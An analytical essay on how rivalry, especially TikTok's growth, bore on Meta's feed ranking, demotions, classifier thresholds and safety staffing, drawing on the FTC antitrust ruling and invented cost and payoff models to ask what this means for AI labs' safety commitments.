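# How competition weakened safety protections in social media feeds, and what this implies for AI labs' commitments

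## How a feed is ranked and where its protections sit

A social media feed is a list of posts that a recommender system, software that predicts which items a user will respond to, selects and orders separately for each person. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all work this way. The companies behind them also add integrity protections, meaning any rule, model or setting intended to reduce harmful content or contact on a platform. These protections can lower the time people spend in an app, tie up engineers or delay a launch, and between 2018 and 2026 several platforms weakened, postponed or left out protections while a rival was gaining on them. AI labs, which also have rivals, have since published safety promises of their own. The older cases therefore bear on what might be called commitment durability, or how well a company keeps a stated safety promise once doing so starts to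 hurt its business. Judging those cases requires some knowledge of how a feed works, because a company can weaken a protection at half a dozen points in the system, and outsiders can see very few of them.

### From a thousand posts to an ordered list

Facebook has described its ranking in more detail than most platforms have. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) follows an imaginary user, Juan, through a single login. New posts from his friends, a Page he follows and a cooking group join a pool of more than a thousand candidates. The system adds posts that it ranked for Juan earlier but that he never saw, and posts he did see that have since started a conversation among his friends. It runs integrity checks on every candidate. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 500, larger neural networks score those posts, and a final pass mixes the types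 of content so that Juan does not get one video after another. This takes about a second. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, gives much the same outline and the same figure of 500.

Scoring begins with separate models that predict how likely Juan is to like a post, comment on it, share it, watch it to the end or hide it. Meta says it has more than 100 such models. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained why platforms predict these reactions when their goal is revenue or loyal users. Every post yields an immediate record of whether the user reacted, but nobody can trace next year's revenue back to a single post. The predictions are not especially accurate. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over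 5% on TikTok, but the systems are powerful in aggregate, over billions of predictions.

The guesses often conflict. Juan may be more likely to like the running video and more likely to comment on the Milky Way article, so the system needs a way of adding likes to comments. Facebook's answer, which Social Media Today reproduced in the company's own notation, is a weighted sum. With the subscripts stripped out and a term added for demotion, it reads:

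score = d × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ)

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is the weight the company gives that response. The factor d represents demotion, which lowers a post's ranking score so that fewer people see it, without removing the post. The factor is 1 for an ordinary post and smaller for a demoted one.

Real systems are more complicated than this. In *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, the software newsletter codepointer found 18 probabilities and one other metric in the sum, based on the code X published in 2026. Four of the weights are negative, so a post loses points if it is likely to make the reader block its author. The weights also change, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter had already revised them once, soon after publishing them in 2023.

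Suppose a platform has three posts to rank and gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a share 10. These numbers are invented.

| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Sum | Demotion factor | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Local news article | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Abusive rant in a group | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.415 |

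Without the demotion, the rant comes first, because people argue in its comments and comments count five times as much as likes. Halving its score drops it to second place, behind the photo. Multiplying the score by 0.3 instead would put the rant last, while multiplying it by 0.7 would leave it at 0.58, still first. In that last case, the platform could truthfully report that it demotes abusive posts, even though this reader's feed would look exactly the same without the rule.

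The protection can also fail without any change to the demotion. If the company doubles the weight on comments to 10, the photo scores 0.60, the article 0.50 and the demoted rant 0.64, which puts the rant back at the top.

How a post is ranked in one person's feed also affects who else sees it, since people can only pass on what they have seen. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and reduced the chance that each user would notice it. A 10% reduction barely changed the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cut it tenfold. This was a toy model, but it suggests that changes to a demotion shouldn't be judged by their size, since a small one may do nothing or may determine whether a post spreads at all.

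### Where each protection acts

The system applies eligibility rules first, when it gathers candidate posts, and the rules depend on where a post comes from. Connected content comes from a user's friends, the Pages they follow and the groups they have joined. Unconnected content comes from accounts the user has neither friended nor followed. Facebook excludes posts it has flagged for breaking its rules from both streams, but Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* says unconnected posts must also meet a stricter set of Recommendation Guidelines. A post that is acceptable from a friend can therefore be barred from recommendation to strangers. In *Recommendation Guidelines*, Rosen (2020), then the company's vice president for integrity, explained that because people have not chosen to follow these accounts, the company owes them more care about what it shows them.

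This distinction matters more as feeds fill up with strangers' posts. X ranks posts from followed and unfollowed accounts together, though according to codepointer it multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by a factor below 1, for example 0.7. In 2023, Narayanan described Facebook and Instagram as midway through a shift from showing people posts from their network to showing them whatever an algorithm picks. The newer design relies on eligibility rules for some of the filtering that users once did by choosing their friends, and posts that get through a gap in those rules reach far more people.

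Detection models, or classifiers, estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, says in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that classifiers now determine which posts stay up, come down or go to a human reviewer. The platform acts on a post when the model's confidence reaches a set level, called the classifier threshold. One classifier can have several thresholds, such as a high one for removal and a lower one for demotion.

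Meta's advertising system worked in a similar way, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz described in a November 2025 Reuters story. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95% certainty of fraud. Suspected fraudsters below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win an ad auction, which is roughly equivalent to demoting a post.

Demotions take effect when the system calculates a post's score. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* explains that the strength of a demotion can depend on how confident the system is and how often the poster has broken rules before. Borderline content gets different treatment. This is legal material that may come close to breaking platform rules but doesn't, and that the company considers harmful. Meta makes gory or sexually suggestive pictures less visible "for those who prefer not to see it". A person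 whose behaviour suggests a taste for such pictures presumably gets less protection from them.

Other protections sit outside the ranking. Friction on sharing, such as a prompt to open an article first, slows the spread of a post whatever its score. Account settings govern contact as well as content, including who may message a teenager and whether a new account starts out private. A safety default is a protection that applies unless the user or the company switches it off. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) lists automatic restrictions for teenagers alongside supervision tools that let parents cap use at as little as 15 minutes a day. Even if a press release presents both the same way, the tools are a much weaker protection than the automatic restrictions because they cover only teenagers whose parents turn them on.

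Human review comes last, after a classifier or a user has flagged something. It can get worse without any change of policy. According to the documents Reuters obtained, Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. The staff aimed to reduce that share to no more than 75%.

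### What a higher threshold does

Every threshold produces two kinds of mistake. Lowering it makes the platform remove more harmless posts, while raising it leaves more harmful posts up. The invented but consistent numbers below show what might happen with a million posts, 10,000 of them harmful, and a well-calibrated classifier, one for which nine in ten posts scored at 0.9 are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful posts removed | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts removed | Precision | Recall |
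|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,050 | 88% | 80% |
| 0.85 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 450 | 93% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 100 | 97% | 30% |

Precision is the share of removals that were correct, and recall is the share of harmful posts that the platform caught. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 leaves up 950 more harmless posts and 5,000 more harmful ones.

The higher the threshold already is, the more harmful posts a platform lets through for each wrongful removal it avoids by raising it further. A post exactly at threshold p is harmful with probability p, so the ratio there is p/(1 − p), or about 2.3 at a threshold of 0.70 and 19 at 0.95. Whether 19 to 1 is acceptable depends on the harm. Many people would put up with 19 rude comments to avoid silencing one person unfairly, but hardly anyone would accept 19 attempts to solicit a child.

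In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. He called this "a tradeoff" and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". Automatic scanning would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and Meta would act on lesser ones only after somebody reported them.

The first figures after the change moved in the direction the arithmetic predicts. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Meta had halved its moderation mistakes, while violent content and bullying on Facebook had increased. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that removals for hateful conduct across Facebook and Instagram fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and removals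 for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. The drop in hateful-conduct removals overstates the effect of the thresholds, because Meta also loosened its hate speech rules at the same time, so fewer posts counted as violations.

Ynetnews reports in *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* that a count of comments aimed at lawmakers found 1,800 violent threats before the change and 7,600 after it. But the figures have no comparison group, and politicians attract more abuse in some seasons than in others.

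Companies tend to publish the more flattering of the two error rates. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide precision for the first time, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the figures at around 91% and 92% by mid-2026. In the table above, though, precision is highest where the platform misses the most harm. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured both rates on Bluesky, a smaller network, and found a precision of 0.837. In a random sample of all posts, recall was 0.222, meaning the service missed nearly four in five harmful posts.

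### The attribution test

A company can weaken a protection while a rival is growing without the two being connected. The attribution test therefore covers three questions for every case: whether the company weakened or withheld a protection, whether the evidence identifies a rival as a reason, and whether anyone measured a change in harm afterwards.

Even the first of these can be hard to settle. In April 2025, Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* still listed posts by creators who repeatedly break the rules among the content the company demotes. Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* record that by July the company had removed that guideline and thirteen others, including one on unsafe reporting about suicide, mostly without giving a reason. Meta may have stopped these demotions, or it may have moved them to another system, as it said it had done with borderline content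 in 2023.

Most cases fail on the second question, which needs to be read strictly. An internal Meta review from April 2025, quoted by Reuters, concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. This finding compares Meta with a rival but doesn't explain why Meta's enforcement was weaker. If anything, it counts against the view that competitors' laxity lowered Meta's standards.

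Reuters also reported a case that meets the other two parts of the test. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's advertising revenue from China. Meta then told the team to pause and later disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share had climbed back to about 16%. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. Revenue is the motive throughout the documents. According to one, staff who vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, although Stone denied that this was a hard limit. Reuters mentioned Meta's race with competitors in AI only as background, which is not evidence of what executives were thinking.

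Revenue and growth targets are the motive people most easily mistake for competition. A company with no competitors would still want more users and more advertising. Competition adds the risk of losing them to a particular rival, but managers usually see that loss as a missed growth target, so the two motives can look identical in the company's figures. Better evidence of competition is a document from before the decision that compares the company with the rival, a target that changed when the rival grew, or a protection that the company restored after the rival declined.

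Zuckerberg presented the changes of January 2025 as a way to let people share their beliefs and to stop wrongful removals. He also announced them less than two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration. The changes can be read as a response to political pressure or as an effort to protect free expression, and probably both motives were at work. Since neither motive depends on having a rival, the episode is poor evidence about competition, though it is good evidence of what thresholds do.

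The best tool for the third question is a holdout experiment, which withholds a feature from a random group of users to measure its effect. Before-and-after comparisons are less reliable because many things besides a policy can change the measured rate of harmful content. When the rates for several kinds of harmful content rose in the third quarter of 2025, Meta attributed this largely to new training for the reviewers who label its samples. When violent content rose again in 2026, Meta cited events in the world. Both explanations are plausible.

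Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition, according to Claims Journal (2026). Users do misremember events and misread questions. But surveys can reveal unwanted private messages, which a review of public posts cannot find.

### How far to trust the record

Court findings are the strongest evidence because both sides have had the chance to challenge them. But courts decide legal questions, and they can hold a company responsible for a harmful design without deciding whether a competitor prompted it. Sworn testimony ranks second, and much of it is public because of the 2026 trials over harm to young users. Witnesses risk perjury and face cross-examination, but they may also be protecting themselves or remembering badly. Documents written at the time, such as the internal Facebook files that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, rank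 third, followed by allegations in complaints and then anonymous accounts.

This order can reverse for evidence of motive. A memo from the week of the decision that cites a rival's growth as the reason for dropping a safeguard is stronger evidence than an executive's denial under oath five years later. But a memo can also mislead if it records one employee's proposal that nobody adopted.

The kinds of evidence are often mixed together. KOAA's *Unsealed court docs allege Meta knew for years about harms* reported testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, that an account could collect 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before a 17th led to suspension. Jayakumar was under oath, but her words reached the public in a brief written by the plaintiffs, who chose what to quote. She also described the limit as very high by industry standards,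 which again fits badly with the idea that Meta was only matching its rivals.

The whole record is selective in this way. Most of the leaks concern Meta, partly because Haugen and later sources worked there and partly because so many people have sued it. Meta has also published more than most companies about its own ranking, so outsiders know better what to look for. An absence of damaging documents from TikTok or YouTube may mean better conduct or merely fewer leaks. Litigants pick the exhibits that help them, and Stone complained that the scam documents "present a selective view". He had an interest in saying so, but the complaint has some merit, because the same cache contained messages in which managers congratulated staff on cutting scams, and those made no headlines.

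The largest gap in the evidence is about protections that survived. If a product team proposed dropping a safeguard because a rival was gaining, and a manager refused, there was no scandal, no injured user to sue, and probably no leaked memo. The known cases can show that competition sometimes weakens protections, and in detail how it happens. But without some count of the refusals, nobody can calculate how often it happens or use that rate to forecast how often an AI lab will give way under the same pressure.

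## How a rival's growth changes the cost of a protection

The most detailed public record of how a rival can hurt a social media company comes from an antitrust suit. At the end of 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, sued Meta, then called Facebook, alleging that it had preserved a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, holding that it has no monopoly now because TikTok and YouTube compete with it for people's time. Much of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) is therefore about how much time TikTok took.

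Meta had reason to emphasize TikTok's strength, because a stronger TikTok meant a smaller market share for Meta and an easier defence. Most of the estimates come from Meta's own files or from experts it paid, and the FTC offered no competing measurements. Some of the files predate the suit, so they are harder to dismiss as material prepared for the defence.

### What TikTok took from Meta

TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, and a year later Meta was blaming it for almost a quarter of Instagram's year-on-year loss in user time. A document for Meta's board reported that usage in the first half of 2020 was 5% lower than expected, partly because of TikTok. It also forecast that TikTok's growth would cost the company $3 billion in advertising revenue.

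By 2021 Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing the time active users spent on Facebook by 4–7% and on Instagram by 4–5%. These averages included many people who had never downloaded TikTok. Among Facebook users who had, the estimated loss was 17–26%, so anyone at Meta who compared the figures could see that the losses might grow several times over as TikTok spread. TikTok's monthly US users have since risen by about 80%, to more than 170 million, and Boasberg inferred that the current effect is probably closer to the higher range. That may be too high, since TikTok's earliest users were probably the keenest on short videos, and Meta has won back some time with Reels, its own short-video format.

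The court gave more weight to occasions when an app suddenly disappeared.

| Event | Change in use of Meta's apps |
|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 (90 minutes) | Facebook time up 7% |
| TikTok ban in India, 2020 (nine months on) | Facebook time up more than 60%, Instagram time up 150% |
| TikTok shutdown in the US, January 2025 (about half a day) | Facebook time up 10% or 12%, Instagram time up 58% or 72%, depending on the measure |

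For India, Meta's expert witness, the economist John List, built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries chosen to match India's usage before the TikTok ban. Over the nine months, Facebook time in the control did not change and Instagram time rose by about 25%. Compared with this control, the ban appears to have roughly doubled Instagram use in India. But Instagram introduced Reels there within two weeks of the ban, so the increase may reflect both the loss of TikTok and the arrival of a replacement. The American shutdown is more recent but was very short, and some people may have opened Instagram mainly to talk about it.

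List also ran an experiment with 6,000 people, paying some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those paid cut their use by about two-thirds. He compared each app's share of the freed time with its share of the person's earlier phone use. A ratio of 1 would mean that people divided the freed time among their usual apps in the same proportions as before. Among people who cut back on Facebook, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok and 2.1 for YouTube. Meta owns Instagram, so it would keep part of any time Facebook lost.

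A protection might make a feed slightly less appealing, and none of this evidence measures how people respond to that. Boasberg acknowledged that bans and outages remove a product entirely, and that no evidence in the case directly tested a small decline in quality. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a group that favours stronger competition enforcement, has objected to the decisive weight he gave to shifts in users' time. The FTC also invoked the "Cellophane fallacy", the mistake of treating customers' readiness to leave as proof of healthy competition when a monopolist has already raised prices or lowered quality until they are close to leaving. Boasberg replied that removing every ad from Facebook raised time there by only 7%, too little for excessive advertising to explain a loss of 17–26% to TikTok.

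The FTC has appealed and was still pressing its case in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). It argues that Boasberg should have considered whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, rather than at the time of the trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service expected an appeal to be difficult, because appeals judges would probably overturn factual findings only for clear error (*Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, 2025). Even if the FTC wins on timing, that will not invalidate the estimates of what TikTok took from Meta.

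### From lost time to targets and staffing

Social media companies sell ads and can show more of them to people who stay longer. They compare themselves with rivals mainly by time spent, because most Americans already use several of the apps. Mosseri testified that "we fight for basis points, .01 percent wins". Meta's advertising revenue was $161 billion in 2024, so if revenue were proportional to time spent, a 0.01% gain in time would be worth about $16 million a year. On the same rough assumption, a protection that reduced time spent by 0.5% would cost about $800 million a year.

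Meta's leaders followed TikTok closely. Alex Schultz, the chief marketing officer, testified that Mosseri had to open a monthly leadership dinner with a full account of TikTok's growth and of Meta's progress on Reels. By then, a holdout experiment had shown that Instagram users with Reels spent about 48% more time in the app than users without it, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Mosseri called Reels the most successful series of features, by that measure, in his 17 years at the company. The published results don't show whether people with Reels saw more harmful material.

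A rival's growth can change how a team treats a protection even if the protection reduces the time users spend on the feed by no more than before. To take invented numbers, suppose a team aims to raise that time by 3% and expects a 4% rise without special effort. It can add a protection that reduces time by 0.5% and still meet the target. If a rival then takes 5%, the forecast becomes a 1% fall, and anything that reduces time makes the shortfall worse. The team may also ask to postpone the protection rather than cancel it, which is easier to defend in a meeting but can leave users without it for years.

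Launch criteria are the conditions that a new feature must meet before the company releases it to everyone. Some teams set limits on how far an important measure may fall in an experiment. Meta had a rule of this kind for advertising. According to an internal presentation, it would increase the number of ads only while their quality was improving. This rule protected the time people spent on the platform, since bad ads drive people away. A limit on unwanted messages to teenagers would be harder to defend in a launch review if those messages had little effect on average time spent. The limit's drawbacks would show up in the experiment within weeks, but its benefit might never show up there.

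Competition also affects where engineers and money go. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and expected to spend $4.5 billion in 2025. It also lost revenue because Reels carried fewer ads, a loss that TikTok estimated at 6% of Meta's advertising revenue in 2022. Meta accepted losses on this scale to keep users from leaving, so it clearly took its rival seriously. But the court record does not show that the money or engineers for Reels came from safety teams.

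The record on safety staffing points to a different cause. According to the FTC's *Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), Rosen wrote in 2019 that integrity work on Instagram was "underfunded" and that "this was deliberate", because he had discussed it explicitly with Zuckerberg. According to another internal document, Instagram's integrity staffing was roughly one-sixth of Facebook's. The FTC also cited a July 2019 analysis that found Instagram had recommended nearly 2 million minors to potential groomers within three months. Meta answered that it had spent $30 billion on safety and security across the company, but the FTC complained that this category was much broader than integrity.

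Rosen's message is strong evidence that Meta knowingly withheld staff, but not that it did so because of TikTok. The FTC blamed a lack of competition, and said Zuckerberg favoured Facebook partly because he worried that Instagram, then less profitable, was drawing people away from it. If so, the threat to Facebook came from an app Meta already owned. Most of these documents date from 2018 and 2019, before Meta's largest recorded losses to TikTok. The documents fail the second part of the attribution test, and they show that a company can neglect protections without much outside pressure.

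### When a protection stops paying for itself

A small model helps to separate the effects. Suppose a protection makes a feed slightly less appealing, people respond by spending less time there, and revenue falls in proportion. A company that cares only about profit keeps the protection if

F + A + U > e × q × R

F is the expected saving in fines and legal damages. A is the revenue from advertisers who would otherwise leave, and U is the revenue from users who would leave because of the harm. On the other side, q is the percentage by which the protection reduces the feed's appeal, e is the percentage by which people cut their time on the feed for each 1% fall in appeal, and R is the feed's annual revenue. A close substitute raises e because people who are a little bored can switch to a similar feed.

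The table applies this to an invented feed with revenue of $10 billion. In every column, the protection reduces the chance of a $500 million penalty from 10% to 4%, which is worth $30 million on average.

| | No close rival | Close rival, harm hard to see | Close rival, harm easy to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in appeal (q) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Time lost per 1% fall (e) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| **Revenue cost** | $40m | $120m | $120m |
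| Fines avoided (F) | $30m | $30m | $30m |
| Advertisers kept (A) | $25m | $25m | $25m |
| Users kept (U) | $20m | $20m | $80m |
| **Total savings** | $75m | $75m | $135m |
| Decision | Keep | Drop | Keep |

The protection, the harm and the law are the same in the first two columns, but in the second, the rival leads the company to decide against the protection. This happens once e exceeds 0.75. To reverse that decision through fines alone, a government would have to raise the penalty from $500 million to more than $1.25 billion, or make it more likely that companies without the protection get caught.

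In the third column, the same rival has the opposite effect. Users who notice the harm can now switch to the rival, so keeping them is worth more to the company. Advertisers who can spend their money elsewhere could have a similar influence. Competition increases the reward for whatever users and advertisers can notice, which sometimes includes safety.

Nobody outside the companies knows the value of e for most protections. Facebook users barely responded to the removal of all ads, while Instagram users responded very strongly to Reels. Demoting posts that people would have spent an hour arguing about could greatly reduce the time they spend on the platform. Blocking spam accounts might not reduce that time, or might even increase it, in which case a profit-seeking company would block them with or without rivals.

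There is slightly better evidence about U, and it is discouraging. Meta regularly surveys people on whether its apps care about users and are good for the world. One internal study found that these opinions had no significant and consistent effect on how often people posted, commented or liked things, or on advertising revenue. If people rarely act on a bad opinion of a company, the third column applies only when harm is very obvious to them.

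The model also overstates the incentive to keep a protection because it ignores delay. It counts a fine in full as soon as the company risks one, but courts may take years to impose it, and the manager who dropped the protection may have a different job by then. At a 10% discount rate, an expected fine of $30 million in five years is worth about $19 million today.

### When two firms make the same choice

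The calculation so far holds the rival's behaviour fixed. Suppose instead that firms A and B are identical and both must decide whether to keep the protection. A firm that drops it alone gains $120 million, of which $80 million comes from the other firm and $40 million comes from time that people would have spent away from both firms. Dropping it still costs that firm $75 million in fines, lost advertising and departing users.

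The table shows each firm's change in profit, in millions of dollars, compared with both keeping the protection. A's result comes first.

| | Harm hard to see | Users notice safety | $60m penalty | Firms judged against each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A drops | +45, −80 | −15, −20 | −15, −80 | −10, −80 |
| Only B drops | −80, +45 | −20, −15 | −80, −15 | −80, −10 |
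| Both drop | −35, −35 | −35, −35 | −95, −95 | −35, −35 |

When harm is hard to see, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by dropping the protection whatever the other does. If B keeps the protection, A gains $45 million by dropping it. If B has already dropped it, A loses $35 million if it drops the protection too and $80 million if it keeps it. Both firms drop it and end up poorer than if neither had, because the user time each hoped to take from the other cancels out.

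The second column assumes that if only one firm drops the protection, $60 million of business moves from that firm to its rival. Keeping the protection is now the better choice for both firms, even though a firm that kept it would still lose money overall if its rival dropped it.

An expected penalty of $60 million on any firm that drops the protection has the same effect on the firms' choices, and any expected penalty above $45 million would be enough. But the penalty has to apply to both firms. If it applies only to A, B drops the protection and A keeps it, losing $80 million to B. A would have good reason to lobby for the penalty's repeal. If the penalty were only $30 million, A would also drop the protection and pay the penalty.

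The last column shows the costs when regulators, journalists and advertisers judge each firm by what the other does. A firm that drops the protection alone pays $130 million, because it looks reckless beside its rival. If both drop it, each pays only the original $75 million, because the lower standard has become normal. Each firm will therefore do what it expects its rival to do.

This difference matters when a company says that competition forced it to drop a protection. In the first column, each firm would have dropped the protection even if the other had kept it, so the other's behaviour is a poor excuse. In the last column, the excuse may be true. Firms in the last column could also keep a mutual promise without outside enforcement, provided each could check on the other. In the first column, either firm would profit from breaking the promise. Because they compete repeatedly, they might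 still keep it if each could quickly see and punish a breach, but most protections operate inside ranking systems, where a rival can't easily see them.

### The argument that competition protects users

Many critics of Facebook have argued that it treated users badly because it had too little competition. Dina Srinivasan, a lawyer who had worked in digital advertising, made this case in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019). Facebook entered a crowded market in 2004 and used privacy to distinguish itself from MySpace, then a much larger social network. It promised in its early policy not to use cookies to collect private information. In 2007, its Beacon advertising program began showing people's friends what they had bought on other websites, and the company retreated after users protested. By 2014 its main rivals had faded, and Facebook started using people's activity on outside websites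 to target advertising. Srinivasan concluded that people give up privacy in exchange for a free service, and that Facebook made them give up more once they had nowhere else to go.

The FTC (2025) similarly argued in its post-trial memorandum that Meta had shown more ads, neglected posts from friends and maintained poor privacy practices because it did not fear losing users. It cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge, and company surveys in which privacy was the biggest reason people doubted that Facebook cared about them.

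The order of events supports Srinivasan. Facebook offered stronger privacy while it had strong rivals and weakened it after they declined, the reverse of what we would expect if competition simply eroded protections. But this is the history of a single company, and other things changed over the same years. Facebook went public in 2012, moved its business to mobile phones and learned how much advertisers would pay for precise targeting. It might have wanted the same data even if its rivals had stayed strong.

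Students choosing between social networks in 2004 could also understand a promise of privacy, and Beacon's effects were easy to notice. Both fit the third column of the cost model, where users notice the harm and can leave. A demotion or a classifier threshold is much less visible. Srinivasan's history may therefore be right about early privacy but offer little evidence of how TikTok's growth affected Meta's hidden protections.

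Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, applied a related idea to moderation. In *How to Regulate (and Not Regulate) Social Media* (2021), he favoured more platforms with different rules and cultures, and privacy law that would require companies to look after the people whose data they hold. Users who found one platform too abusive or too strict could move to another, and no single company's mistakes would determine what everyone could say or see.

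This depends on the platforms being different, and evidence from the Meta trial suggests they are similar. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Reels and YouTube's Shorts are "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable" to users. Companies with similar products can still compete on safety if customers can compare it, as car buyers do with crash ratings. But users can't look up the chance that a feed will recommend a teenager's account to a predator.

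### Why the court rejected the quality argument

The FTC needed to prove that Meta could make its apps worse without losing money. Because the apps are free, the FTC argued that a decline in quality was equivalent to a price increase. The District Court addressed three versions of this argument.

The first concerned ads, whose share of Facebook's main feed more than tripled between 2014 and early 2025, by the FTC's count. Boasberg replied that the ads had become more relevant and the apps had gained many features, so more ads did not prove that the product had become worse overall. He also found that people dislike ads only slightly, since removing ads changed their behaviour so little.

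Falling survey scores did not persuade Boasberg either. Meta's researchers testified that the scores mainly followed news about the company. They rose when Zuckerberg promised to give away much of his wealth, and they varied widely between countries even though the apps were identical. The FTC took unhappy people's continued use of Facebook as a sign that they had no alternative. Boasberg pointed out that many had been moving to TikTok.

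The FTC's last argument was that Meta had neglected posts from friends, even though people said they wanted more of them. Boasberg found instead that friends were posting less. He also relied on an experiment in which Facebook showed some users 20% more friend content and others 20% less. Time spent hardly changed in either group, whereas Reels, which consists of strangers' videos, had increased it enormously. He concluded that people's behaviour was a better guide to their wishes than their survey answers.

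Boasberg's ruling mostly does not address Srinivasan's historical claim. He did not rule separately on privacy. He thought it impossible to believe that people would prefer the apps as they were ten years earlier, but he left open the possibility that today's apps are worse than they would have been with more competition. Because he required proof of a monopoly at the time of trial, he did not decide whether Facebook had one when it weakened its privacy promises.

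Time spent is a reasonable measure of whether two apps compete, but a much worse measure of whether either is good for its users. The friend-content experiment could mean that people don't care much about their friends' posts, or that they care in a way that doesn't change how long they scroll. Someone who sees a cousin's baby pictures and puts the phone down may be more satisfied than someone who watches strangers for another half hour.

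The FTC's economist, Scott Hemphill, made a version of this objection at trial, arguing that user numbers and time spent are weak measures of quality. Boasberg doubted his objectivity, with some reason, because Hemphill had urged the agency to investigate Meta before it hired him. But the point doesn't depend on who makes it, since people can spend an hour on an angry argument and later regret it.

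Averages also hide rare but serious harm. A 2021 Meta document quoted in the FTC's findings estimated that every day about one in 100 American teenagers on Instagram encountered a conversation with an adult that looked like grooming. If each of those teenagers responded by spending a tenth less time on the app, total teenage use would fall by only about 0.1%. A product team could miss a drop that small or attribute it to the start of the school term.

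People may keep using an app they wish did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2023) found that American college students would need an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it. But the same students would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to deactivate it. Much of what kept them on TikTok was the fear of missing out, which cannot be distinguished from satisfaction by looking only at time spent.

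### What formal models of competing recommenders prove

The payoff table assumes its results, but several computer scientists have tried to derive such results from how recommender systems learn. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2023) models two platforms whose algorithms must sometimes recommend unfamiliar items to discover what people like. Users choose the platform they expect to serve them best, and each platform wants as many users as possible.

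They proved that competition does not fully align the platforms with users' interests. If each platform keeps its own data, people can stay stuck on one with a worse algorithm, because everyone else's data is there and nobody gains by moving alone. If the platforms share their data, each user would rather let others put up with the experimental recommendations, so the systems experiment too little. Both failures occur even though the users in the model judge their own interests correctly. But the model includes no protections and no harmful posts that hold people's attention, so it can't be used to tell whether a rival's growth makes a company less careful.

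Better technology may not solve the problem. In a second paper from the same year, *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan, Steinhardt and Haghtalab found that more accurate predictions can leave users as a whole worse served. When data is poor, rival companies may make different guesses about the same kind of person, so most people can find a company that suits them. As the data improves, all the companies may settle on the guess that suits the majority, leaving the minority with no good option. This is a problem for Balkin's hope that people will be able to choose between different platforms.

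*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) comes closer to the question of harmful content. It models competition between creators on a single platform, who can make their posts better or use tricks to attract attention. The paper shows that ranking posts by engagement can serve users worse than recommending them at random. This result depends on the assumption that tricks raise engagement without benefiting anyone, which is true of much clickbait but not of everything people find hard to resist.

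Firms may also differ in how much they stand to lose from an unsafe product. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a market for language models in which such a product damages an established company's reputation more than a newcomer's. The newcomer can sacrifice less performance for safety, and may therefore need far less data to enter the market. In the cost model above, F and A would be smaller for the newcomer, so it might drop a protection that the established company still found worth keeping. The established company would then face a close rival with less reason to be careful.

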